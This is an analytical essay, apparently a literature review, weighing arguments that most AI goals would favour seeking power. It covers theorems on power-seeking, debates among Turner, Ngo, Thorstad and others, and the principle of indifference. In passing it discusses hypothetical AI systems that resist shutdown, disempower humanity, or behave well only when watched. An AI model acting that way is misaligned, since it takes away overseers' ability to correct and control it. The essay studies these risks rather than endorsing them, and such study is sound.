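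These results support some of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, its options include the dead agent's, so survival gives it more power. Free information never reduces power, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's range in every direction if they help it whatever its goal, though Tarsney thinks this involves a good deal of idealisation. An agent that values the extra power may also accept some loss or risk to get it.

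Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority rarely if ever hold between real options, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. In Gallow's game of Russian roulette, for example, being alive gives an agent more power than being dead, but that doesn't settle whether to risk death for a larger set of choices.

### No complete ranking by power

Tarsney's four definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair and still predict which situation a random agent is more likely to choose.

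In a simple example, an agent has two options and there are three possible outcomes. With option A, the agent removes one outcome of its choice, and the other two get a probability of 1/2 each. With option B, it raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

Suppose the agent's utilities are (0, 1, 1), so that one outcome is bad and two are good. With A, it removes the bad outcome and has an expected utility of 1. With B, it raises the probability of one good outcome to 3/5 and has an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses A. An agent with utilities (1, 0, 0) wants only one of the outcomes. Its expected utility is 1/2 with A and 3/5 with B, so it chooses B.

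One source of random agents could always produce the first pattern, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, and another could always produce the second, with each outcome equally likely to be the good one. Neither source favours any outcome over another, yet all agents from one choose A and all agents from the other choose B. These sources break Tarsney's rule that every region of utility functions must have some probability, but sources that satisfy it can be as close to these two as we like. So if a definition of power ranks A above B, agents from some source that satisfies the rule will probably choose B, and if it ranks B above A, agents from another will probably choose A.

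Between these extremes, the utilities can be rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x. Option A is then worth (1 + x)/2 and option B is worth 3/5 + x/5, so A is better whenever x is more than 1/3. If the three original utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, A is better two times in three. If they came from a source that usually puts the middle outcome close to the worst, B would be better most of the time.

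One natural measure of an agent's power is the highest probability it can give to each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. By this measure, option A offers slightly more power (0.69) than option B (0.65), but agents with only one outcome worth having still choose B. Tarsney describes such agents as hard to please. They want the power to make a rare good outcome more likely, while easily pleased agents want the power to avoid a rare bad one. To know which kind of power an agent will want, we need to know something about where its utilities came from.

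### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation has higher expected utility for any agent, whether easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but slightly less control lowers expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

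An agent might still decline to seek power if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require great sacrifices. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about a superhuman AI that could plausibly gain near-absolute power than about one among many competitors, where even the strongest could not hope to gain it. This prediction depends mostly on the possibility of domination, which is an assumption about an AI's abilities and surroundings, not its goals.

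Tarsney's definition also leaves open whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he does not prove that most goals favour disempowering others.

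### How the description changes the count

Thorstad changes the count by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. In the fork from the previous section, shutdown was the best end state in only a quarter of the permutations. If Dreamland has nine states, it contains nine of the twelve end states. A patient agent then does best to enter Dreamland in three quarters of the permutations, even though it has no more influence on the outside world there than if it were shut down.

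Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could make AI systems safer just by telling them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has sympathy for this second answer, but thinks it gives up the style of counting that made agents seem likely to avoid shutdown. If nine similar states can count as one, we need a reason to count the three states beyond the room separately. The obvious reason is that the agent cares about the differences between them, and that is a claim about its goals. (Rules that give equal probability to unknown possibilities face the same difficulty, since the answer changes with the way one lists the possibilities.)

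There may be no majority in favour of power if goals concern whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Suppose a robot presses a red or a green button on each of three turns. If it presses red first, an engineer disconnects the buttons and the robot's screen stays blank. If it presses green first, each later press changes the picture. Four sequences of pictures are possible after green and only one after red. If the robot's goals concern only what it sees, and each of the five sequences is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its buttons connected four times in five. But suppose its goals also concern which buttons it presses, and it can still press them once they are disconnected. Four histories then follow each first press, so if each history is equally likely to be its favourite, the robot keeps its buttons connected only half the time.

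Turner himself showed that the general tendency towards power disappears for utility functions over complete histories of actions and observations. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has drawn on the related point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which AI Impacts sets out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. We therefore can't infer that something wants power merely because we can describe it as maximising utility.

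Richard Ngo put a similar objection to Turner. He argued that an agent that acts partly at random can be very simple, but only an extremely complicated utility function would describe it as a maximiser, and a count of all utility functions would include many such functions. Turner agreed that there might be no convergence under a uniform weighting over utility functions on whole histories, but answered that the reward functions people write have more structure. They usually add up reward over time and depend on what the agent observes, so the same ways of earning reward work in many situations, and staying safe helps an agent keep using them. He also suggested that if simpler utility functions counted for more, most of the weight might fall on power-seeking ones. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some convergence, but they replace "most possible goals" with "most goals of the kind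 people specify" or "most simple goals".

The same issue explains much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney. In Gallow's model, two options never lead to the same world, so one option can never offer everything that another does and more. Of Tarsney's four kinds of power, only permuted inclusion can then hold between Sia's options, and it gives the weakest guarantee. If the agents in Tarsney's model cared about their actions, he notes, one might hate seeking power so much that no advantage could persuade it, so convergence could not be absolute. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent, it seems as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so a majority might still favour power on balance.

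### What it takes to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that resources promote an agent's goals, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what that means. On the most familiar account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Opening an umbrella promotes my goal of staying dry if it improves my chances of staying dry. But this account needs a baseline to compare those chances with, and the obvious candidates fail. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet it plainly does when a job applicant is certain to be hired unless he annoys the department by following up.

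Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Specifying the alternative can make an alarming claim harmless. For example, Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. This gives us reason to fear Brett only if we expect him to face that choice.

Sharadin argues that the case of resources is similar. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but AI systems may rarely face only those two options. A more worrying claim, that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal, is false. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class does better without the million. Another account of promotion, on which an action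 promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, gives the same result, since an extra dollar doesn't bring a millionaire any closer to having gum.

Some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, have no natural stopping point. Sharadin replies that Bostrom has not shown that most goals are like this. Sharadin also argues that even if extreme resources would help with such a goal, trying to get them is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and can fail in worse ways.

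This is a good objection to the claim that almost every goal favours extreme resources, but it does not refute the weaker claim that more goals favour extra resources than oppose them. Tarsney's theorems already compare one situation with another, and they allow for agents that have no use for extra power. If agents could get more resources without giving anything up or closing off any options, the buyer of gum would be indifferent to them and agents with more demanding goals would want them, so the weaker claim would hold. Sharadin's point about the difficulty of acquiring resources matters more, because real agents do have to give things up to get them, and a count of goals does not show how much.

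The drawbacks of seeking power, and the alternatives to it, depend on an AI's circumstances. Sharadin observes that a basic income for every agent, including artificial ones, would ensure that none had to choose between extreme resources and nothing. He uses this example to show how narrow the dangerous case is, and does not propose it as a safety policy. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the opposite circumstances in a reply to critics of their work on AI risk. They accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals, and suggest strengthening those arguments by assuming more about its environment. For example, people might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely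 to lead to catastrophe, because an AI could expect little if it left things as they were.

Cappelen and colleagues would estimate the risk by multiplying the answers to three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They don't need the product to be large, because they treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. Only the first question is about the AI's goals, and the second is about what people will do.

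## From a count of goals or plans to a prediction about one system

Even if premise (1) is true and most possible goals favour power, a company about to train one particular system still needs a reason to think that the system's goal will be one that favours power.

In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to inferring what engineers will produce from what is common among the designs they could produce. Almost every way of bolting together the parts of a bicycle gives something nobody could ride, yet nearly all the bicycles in shops work, because factories don't pick arrangements at random.

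Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, wrote that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety as a high priority. He objected that many people had treated the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as nearly enough to establish a high risk, when substantial further premises were needed. He did not think either idea was wrong. He kept the older arguments' intuition that systems more powerful than people would be dangerous if their goals differed from ours, and that developers might find it hard to rule out subtle but important differences. Anyone who argues this way has to explain why ruling them out would be hard, which requires looking at how developers build the systems.

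### Building in intelligence and building in goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A claim about engineering would have to be about the process that produces them. Richard Ngo's post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* and the discussion beneath it consider one such claim, the process orthogonality thesis. On one formulation, one part of the development process builds in intelligence and another builds in goals, and each could vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works. If training worked this way, making a system more capable would not narrow down its goals.

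One commenter objected that a strong version of the thesis must be wrong for trained systems, because a system has to learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training. The commenter still thought that capabilities could improve faster than alignment. Ngo agreed that the thesis is somewhat true as an idealisation, since some changes to training affect only what a system can do and others affect only what it aims at. But he thought it broke down on closer inspection. For example, the sequence of tasks that an agent would need to work through to become generally intelligent would presumably shape its goals too.

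An exchange between Garfinkel and a reader about the system that chooses posts for a Facebook user's feed shows why such details matter. The reader supposed that Facebook trained the system by reinforcement learning to keep users engaged, and asked whether instrumental convergence would apply if the company scaled it up far enough. Garfinkel agreed that the thesis carries over to reinforcement learning as an abstract principle. But he said he would be surprised if this system ever threatened humanity, however much data and computing power went into it. If the reward was the length of a browsing session, the system would have no objectives that reached beyond the session. It would also have to explore a range of policies, most of which earn very little reward, to learn complex schemes for manipulating the outside world.

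The reader answered that Facebook has a reason to reward engagement over a much longer period. A post that starts a furious argument may keep someone on the site for hours and then drive them away for months, and a system rewarded only for today's session would learn to show more posts like it. Rewarding engagement over a longer period would make long-term schemes more useful to the system. Counting goals could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the company would reward and what training could find.

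### The distant planet

Defenders of counting can accept all this and still think that a count tells us something. In the discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one commenter used the example of the Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way that is farthest from us. We know almost nothing about its surface, but we can be very confident that it doesn't match a map of Earth, because that map is a tiny part of the space of possible surfaces. The commenter thought we should stay confident even though planets are not random draws from that space and the one Earth-sized planet we have seen up close does match the map. The commenter argued that, in the same way, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that AI will be fine by default.

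The commenter made the same point with a game. You meet people who are about to roll a loaded die with many sides. At first you think only one symbol makes something bad happen. Then they tell you that every symbol but one does. You should now expect a bad result, even though you know the symbols are not equally likely.

These examples show that a count can be informative about a process that isn't random. They work because we have no reason to think that the process favours the small region. The process that formed the distant planet had nothing to do with the map of Earth. If we learned that engineers had built the planet from a copy of the map, we would no longer care how few possible surfaces match it. Ngo gave a similar answer, that building something already narrows the possibilities to a small part of the whole.

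The commenter replied that rolling a loaded die does this too. That is true, but it matters who loaded it. If we have no idea which symbol the loading favours, we might reasonably apply the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Each symbol is then equally likely to be the favourite, so the estimate from the count doesn't change. If someone loaded the die to roll the one good symbol, the result depends mainly on that person's skill. Developers are trying to load the die this way, and the dispute is about how well they can do it.

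The size of the majority also matters. A map of Earth is such a specific guess that even a process that favoured it a million times over would probably produce something else. At the fork in Turner's kind of environment, by contrast, 18 of the 24 reward assignments favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown, so a process that made each of those 6 three times as likely as each of the 18 would even the odds.

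Ngo doubted that anyone had shown the "vast majority" of goals to be dangerous. Bostrom had written only of "a wide range" of goals, which Ngo considered a much weaker claim. The commenter defended the stronger claim by pointing out that people had tried to think of a safe goal and failed. Even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" had seemed likely to end in catastrophe once someone spelled out the details. Ngo answered that he could have that goal himself without causing a catastrophe, because he can have bounded goals, meaning goals that a limited result would satisfy.

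The commenter then asked him to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet. The aliens have trained him to be smarter and faster than they are, and they tell him to put a berry on a plate. He notices that he could easily kill them, take over their computer and rescue his comrades on Earth. The commenter concluded that he would not put the berry on the plate. But he would care about other things, so the story doesn't show what an agent would do if it wanted only to move the berry. Ngo called the argument for a vast majority circular because it assumes that goals are unbounded and concerned with consequences by default, then concludes that bounded goals are hard to get. The commenter didn't think it made that assumption but admitted that Ngo might be right.

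They also disagreed about where to begin if one knows very little about AI. Ngo suggested starting from the record of earlier technology, which is that "we build things that do what we want". The commenter said one could equally well compare AI with an invasive species that displaces native ones, or with the many inventions that did their job but had harmful side effects. The space of possible goals was one more comparison. If the count is treated only as one comparison among several, the two were not far apart. Ngo accepted that the classic arguments had rightly moved people towards taking the danger seriously, and the commenter gave even odds that people had moved too far. The commenter also welcomed work on how AI systems come to have goals, comparing it to the arrival of geologists who know how continents drift and can say which maps are likely.

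### Permuted values

The power-seeking theorems count the ways of rearranging an agent's values among outcomes. Thorstad calls facts about these rearrangements motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If an AI values being shut down above everything else, the fact that most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on makes no difference to its behaviour.

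He therefore looks for a more charitable reading, in which the theorems are about other agents that could easily have existed in place of a given AI. On this reading, an AI that accepts shutdown does so by luck. A slightly different design or training environment could have given it one of the rearranged sets of values, so if developers trained many such systems, many of them would resist shutdown.

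Thorstad answers that a permutation of an agent's values may not be one the agent could easily have had. He finds it implausible that, with different parents, genes and upbringing, he could easily have come to think robbery mildly good and helping old ladies terrible. Adding more possible crimes to his example of the old lady does little to make this more plausible.

Whether extra crimes matter depends on how an upbringing can fail. Suppose that one upbringing in a hundred fails completely, and that each person it fails develops a taste for one crime. A longer list of crimes affects which one that person likes, but the probability of liking any crime is 1% whether the list has three entries or a thousand. Now suppose instead that people have to learn to avoid each crime separately, and that each lesson has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. With three crimes, the probability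 that at least one lesson fails is about 0.3%. With a thousand, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

People mostly seem to learn something closer to a general aversion than a list of separate prohibitions, since a person who understands why robbery is wrong doesn't need another lesson for each new kind of robbery. A network that learned a general aversion to harming people wouldn't need a separate lesson for each kind of harm either. If it learned only separate prohibitions, the number of possible harms would matter a great deal. Thorstad is right that the count alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, but his example can't rule out that an AI would learn only separate prohibitions.

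He expects AI systems to learn morality well enough, arguing that a superintelligent agent could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. This comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because an agent can conclude that one outcome is morally better and still prefer the other. If the orthogonality thesis is true, even a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. A participant in the discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* made a similar point, that no mechanism common to all designs makes a system adopt the goals it can model. The participant also recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the case for AI risk, had at first dismissed alignment research because he thought moral truths would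 motivate any machine clever enough to learn them.

Thorstad offers some evidence from language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that people tell to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and that gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments faster. Thorstad presented this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It refused to consider the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model would not misread the instruction as Russell's machine does. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would want because, as Thorstad observes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to admit it.

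In his defence, his criticism of the theorems doesn't depend on his optimism about moral learning. Anyone who wants to use permutations to predict what a trained system will do has to show that training could easily produce the permuted values, and the theorems can't show this because they contain no model of how an agent learns its values. He may also mean by moral learning what happens to most children, who come to care about other people as well as learning what adults call wrong. On that reading, he is making an empirical claim about what gradient descent does with human writing and human feedback, not assuming that knowledge brings motivation. But the comparison with his own upbringing gives that claim only limited support, because he started with a human brain, unlike a neural network.

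In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even a correct prediction that a system will seek power would not be a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that an agent might want to be well placed to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also argues that resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

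### Counting plans instead of goals

Some writers have tried to avoid the question of what an AI wants by counting plans. In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, asked readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. Readers know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as a fast-running whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Bensinger argued that carrying out such a plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone. He attributed the danger to the task itself, whether or not the plan's author had anything against people. Another writer, Zack Davis, put the idea more briefly, calling instrumental convergence a fact about reality and not about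 AI psychology.

The idea has some appeal because almost any enormous project goes better with more energy, materials and computing power, and with nobody able to interfere. A plan that keeps people safe has to meet many conditions besides achieving its goal, and few successful plans would meet them by accident.

In January 2026, Turner replied that Bensinger and Davis were no longer talking about instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favour similar actions, such as seeking power. Their claim is that most plans that would achieve a hard goal are dangerous, which he called success-conditioned convergence. He argued that both kinds of claim require assumptions about psychology, by which he means anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals, reasoning habits and search method.

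Turner agrees that reality restricts what an AI can do. In his example, he stands in a hallway between a room of bananas and a room of apples. Each room has a one-way door, and he has only a few minutes. He can't eat both fruits, whatever he wants and however he thinks, but his preferences still determine which room he enters.

The corresponding constraint in AI safety is the alignment tax, the reduction in the chance of success that comes from using only safe plans. If the best plan of any kind would succeed 90% of the time and the best safe plan 70% of the time, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world and on what the AI can do in it. An AI that cares only about success will choose the dangerous plan, while one that cares enough about safety will choose the safe one.

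At one extreme, a task may have no safe plan. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, where the danger comes from the task itself. At the other extreme, safe plans are as easy to find and as likely to work as any others, so any danger comes from the AI's psychology. Bensinger and Davis are concerned with tasks in between.

Turner also argues that the random draw assumes something about the AI's psychology. Drawing plans according to their length and discarding those that would fail is one way of choosing, and other choosers would end up with different plans. An AI that hates lying would settle on a different plan from one that hates people, even if both chose from the same set.

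A simple model shows how the number of dangerous plans and the AI's psychology work together. Suppose that an AI considers successful plans in random order, rejects any that it recognises as dangerous and carries out the first one left. It never rejects a safe plan by mistake, but it misses some of the dangerous ones. The odds that its chosen plan is dangerous are then

(dangerous plans per safe plan) × (share of dangerous plans that it misses).

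The corresponding probabilities are:

| Dangerous plans per safe plan | It rejects none | It misses 1 in 1,000 | It misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% |

An imperfect filter removes most of the risk if there are 99 dangerous plans for every safe one, but barely helps if there are a million. So the count can matter a great deal even when the AI is trying to be safe. But this model is based on the assumption that the AI comes across safe and dangerous plans in proportion to how many of each there are. If its training leads it to think of safe plans first, the number of dangerous plans it would think of later will matter much less.

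Turner did not argue that advanced AI would be safe. He allowed that a weaker conjecture might be true, namely that training an AI hard for success gives it a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. He also considered the argument that companies will prefer systems that put success first because those systems are more profitable. This argument is about competition between companies, and it supports a prediction of danger only through that competition's effect on the kind of AI they build.

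### Gas in two containers

The best reply to Turner came from a commenter on his post, who accepted that an AI's design matters in principle but doubted that this tells us much. Someone who closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, hoping to end up with more than 55% of the particles on one side, will fail. A good first explanation is that only an extremely small share of the possible arrangements has that many particles on one side. A device that tracked every particle (physicists call an imaginary version Maxwell's demon) could succeed by moving the door very quickly to let particles through in only one direction, but the first explanation is still a good one.

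The commenter thought AI might be similar. Perhaps most programs that would lead to a whole-brain emulation would also kill everyone, and perhaps this is roughly why a real AI with that task would kill everyone. The commenter took no firm position on this, and objected only to dismissing the idea because a different distribution of programs is possible. Turner replied that we still can't separate the problem from how we generate distributions over programs. The commenter answered that it can be fair to blame the space of programs itself, leaving implicit an even weighting or a weighting by length, just as we blame the space of arrangements with the gas.

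This is a stronger comparison than the distant planet, because the count is part of a well-tested explanation of how gases behave. But the count works for gas because of three other facts. Collisions keep rearranging the particles, so almost any starting arrangement soon leads to an even spread. The person closing the door doesn't see the individual particles or respond to where they are. And with so many particles, almost all arrangements are close to even. If each particle is independently equally likely to be on either side, 100 particles will be split more unevenly than 55 to 45 about 27% of the time. With 10,000 particles, the probability of a split more uneven than 55% to 45% is less than one in 10²², and a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

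The comparison with a gas fits only if different training methods lead to much the same mixture of safe and dangerous plans, just as different starting arrangements of gas lead to the same even spread. Whether a plan is dangerous must also have almost no effect on whether it is selected, except by changing how well the plan succeeds. And dangerous plans must outnumber safe ones by enough to outweigh any remaining preference for safe plans.

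Present training methods don't select goals or plans at random. Gradient descent changes a network in response to what it does, and developers give harmful behaviour low scores and revise their methods when they notice it. A language model also learns from human writing, so the first plans it produces are likely to resemble people's plans, which seldom involve killing everyone, even for large projects.

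However, the device at the door works only if it can detect where the particles are. If developers can't distinguish a dangerous plan from a safe one, or if a system behaves well only when it expects them to check, their scores won't favour the safe plans. Bensinger's argument is about goals that people can't yet achieve. They would find plans for those goals the hardest to judge, and would have the fewest examples of their own to offer. The gas comparison is therefore more plausible for those goals than for the tasks AI systems do now, but it still needs evidence that dangerous plans are so numerous.

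In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter imagined every possible setting of a gigantic neural network's parameters. The commenter argued that only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one, and that making those settings likely would require putting in a lot of very specific information. The post's author replied that most of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would give the animal legs. Natural selection has still produced legs again and again, although the count alone might suggest that intelligent animals almost never have them.

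The author said that nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that produces friendly AI as reliably as evolution produces legs, and did not claim that training will do so. Developers put a lot of specific information into training through human writing and human ratings, but it may not be the right information. The commenter compared a count to a diffuse, growing mole, which is reason to worry and get a check-up but doesn't prove cancer. The author agreed that counts provide some evidence, but thought they should change our views less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

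## When equal probabilities are justified

A defender of counting can accept that training doesn't pick goals evenly and still give every goal the same probability. The defender uses these probabilities to represent an observer's ignorance of the AI's goals, not how training works. On this view, someone with no more reason to expect one goal than another should consider them equally likely, so if most goals favour power, the AI will probably seek it.

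This defence relies on the principle of indifference. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer explains why the principle is hard to deny. Suppose that probability measures how much reason we have to believe something. If we had more reason to believe A than B, we would have a reason to prefer A. So if we have no reason to prefer either, we have equal reason to believe each, and the two are equally probable.

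*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often, so the fairness of dice is not evidence for the principle. Anyone who gave equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest would expect to see dice balancing on their corners.

### The chord and the cube

At the end of the nineteenth century, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published several problems in which the principle gives conflicting answers. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) works through the most famous one. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly chosen chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

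- If every endpoint is equally likely, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle.
- If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. The triangle's sides are half a radius from the centre, and any chord closer than that is longer.
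- If every midpoint is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. The chord is longer when its midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Van Fraassen's simpler example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. The volumes go up to 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Length, area and volume describe the same cubes, and there is no reason in the question to prefer one of them.

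Many writers have answered that such questions are incomplete until someone specifies which quantity is evenly spread. Van Fraassen replies that this answer gives up the principle, because the principle was meant to supply probabilities when that information is missing.

### The same problem with goals

One reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* summed up the case for counting with two lists. The first is very long and begins "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS". The second has one entry, "The goal is HELPFULNESS".

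The proportion of goals that favour power depends on how finely one describes the goals. Suppose that goals of collecting things favour power and goals of helping people do not. If the goals are helping people, collecting stamps and collecting coins, two in three favour power. Merging the last two into "collecting something" reduces the proportion to one in two. Then splitting helping people into teaching them, curing them and keeping them company reduces it to one in four.

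Sometimes one way of dividing the possibilities is clearly the natural one. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could get 1/6 by treating "a three", "a four" and "something else" as equally likely, then treating "a club" and "not a club" as equally likely, but nobody would find this as natural. There is no standard set of goals like the 52 cards in a pack. Many goals also vary by degree, so any list of them could be divided more finely.

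An agent's patience is an example. In the power-seeking theorems, the discount rate γ sets how much an agent values later rewards. Suppose we know only that γ is between 0 and 0.99, and that the agent has a use for power if γ is above 0.9. If all values of γ are equally likely, the probability that it has a use for power is 0.09/0.99, or about 9%. But we could also describe the agent by its horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account:

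horizon = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The horizon is then between 1 and 100 steps, and the agent has a use for power if its horizon is longer than 10. If all horizons are equally likely, the probability is 90/99, or about 91%. Each description determines the other, so they contain the same information. Not knowing how patient the agent is gives no reason to choose 91% over 9%.

### Symmetry

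Some defenders of the principle have tried to find the right description by looking for symmetries. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that probabilities should stay the same under any change that makes no difference to the problem. For example, it shouldn't matter whether we measure the cubes in centimetres or inches. For quantities that can only be positive, such as length, this means every doubling gets the same probability. If the edges are between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that an edge is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 63%, and calculating with areas or volumes gives the same answer.

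The rule fails on another of the examples that van Fraassen discusses. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. If we apply the rule to water's share of the total, the probability that at least half is water is 50%. If we apply it to the ratio of wine to water, the probability is 10%.

Assuming symmetry has also led to accurate predictions. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor would cross one of a set of parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and all angles and distances from the nearest line are equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Experiments agree closely. But this works because nobody is aiming the needle. Van Fraassen holds that such predictions succeed only when the physical situation happens to have the symmetry that the calculation assumes.

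The power-seeking theorems also rely on a symmetry, since they treat every way of shuffling an agent's values among outcomes alike. To base a prediction on that symmetry, one would need to show that training treats the shuffled goals alike, which it generally doesn't. If a network's goal is to help users, swapping the values of helping and harming them will usually change its behaviour and therefore its scores. Two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training will get the same scores, but the training method's inductive bias could still favour one of them.

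### Rejecting or repairing the principle

Eva (2019) reports in *Principles of Indifference* that philosophers widely reject the principle as a rule of ideal rationality because of these paradoxes. Van Fraassen, Belrose and Pope reject it outright. If they are right, the defender can't infer equal probabilities from ignorance.

Huemer thinks that outright rejection has a high price. Evidence can tell us how probable a hypothesis is only if we begin with some probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is

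P(h given e) = P(h and e)/P(e),

and if the terms on the right have no values, neither does the one on the left. Anyone who refuses to assign probabilities before seeing evidence could then never say that the evidence makes a theory likely. This shows that we need a starting point, but not that it has to be an even one. Many people who use probability in this way start from their own judgement. They could judge that an AI will probably seek power, but they would need a reason other than the count.

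Huemer's solution is to apply the principle only at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Applying the principle to the lamp gives a 1/2 probability that it is on, but applying it to the marble's colour gives 1/3. Huemer says that 1/3 is right because the marble's colour explains the state of the lamp.

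Huemer treats causes as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later ones, and parts as more basic than wholes. He also applies the rule to minds. Suppose scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful and 50,000 pleasant. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely would give pain a probability of 1/3. Huemer instead treats the physical states as equally likely, because they determine how the brain feels, and gets 2.5%.

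The restriction settles some of the paradoxes. In one, a driver takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. The probability that the journey takes at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if all times are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the car's speed determines how long the journey takes. He accepts that other cases may have no answer or may need another rule. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, says it is not obvious how the restriction would apply to the cube factory.

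Smithson also argues that even at the most basic level, the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Suppose an unknown process that can produce A or B has produced A 98 times in a row. If the process has a fixed chance of producing A, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability of another A is 99%. Smithson adds the hypothesis that the process had a fixed chance of producing A until now and will never produce it again. This hypothesis fits the 98 results equally well. If both hypotheses began with the same probability, and any other hypotheses fit the results much worse, the probability of another A is only about 49.5%.

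The philosopher Roger White (2010) defends the principle by blaming the paradoxes on mistaken judgements about evidence. In the cube factory, an edge of up to 1 cm means a face of up to 1 cm², and an edge of 1 to 2 cm means a face of 1 to 4 cm². Suppose we have as much reason to believe that the edge is shorter than 1 cm as that it is longer, and as much reason to believe that a face is between 0 and 1 cm² as that it is between 1 and 2 cm². Then we have as much reason to believe that a face is between 1 and 2 cm² as that it is between 1 and 4 cm². That can't be right, because the wider range includes the narrower one and other sizes that the cube might well have. So at least one of our judgements of equal evidence was wrong, and the principle did not cause the contradiction.

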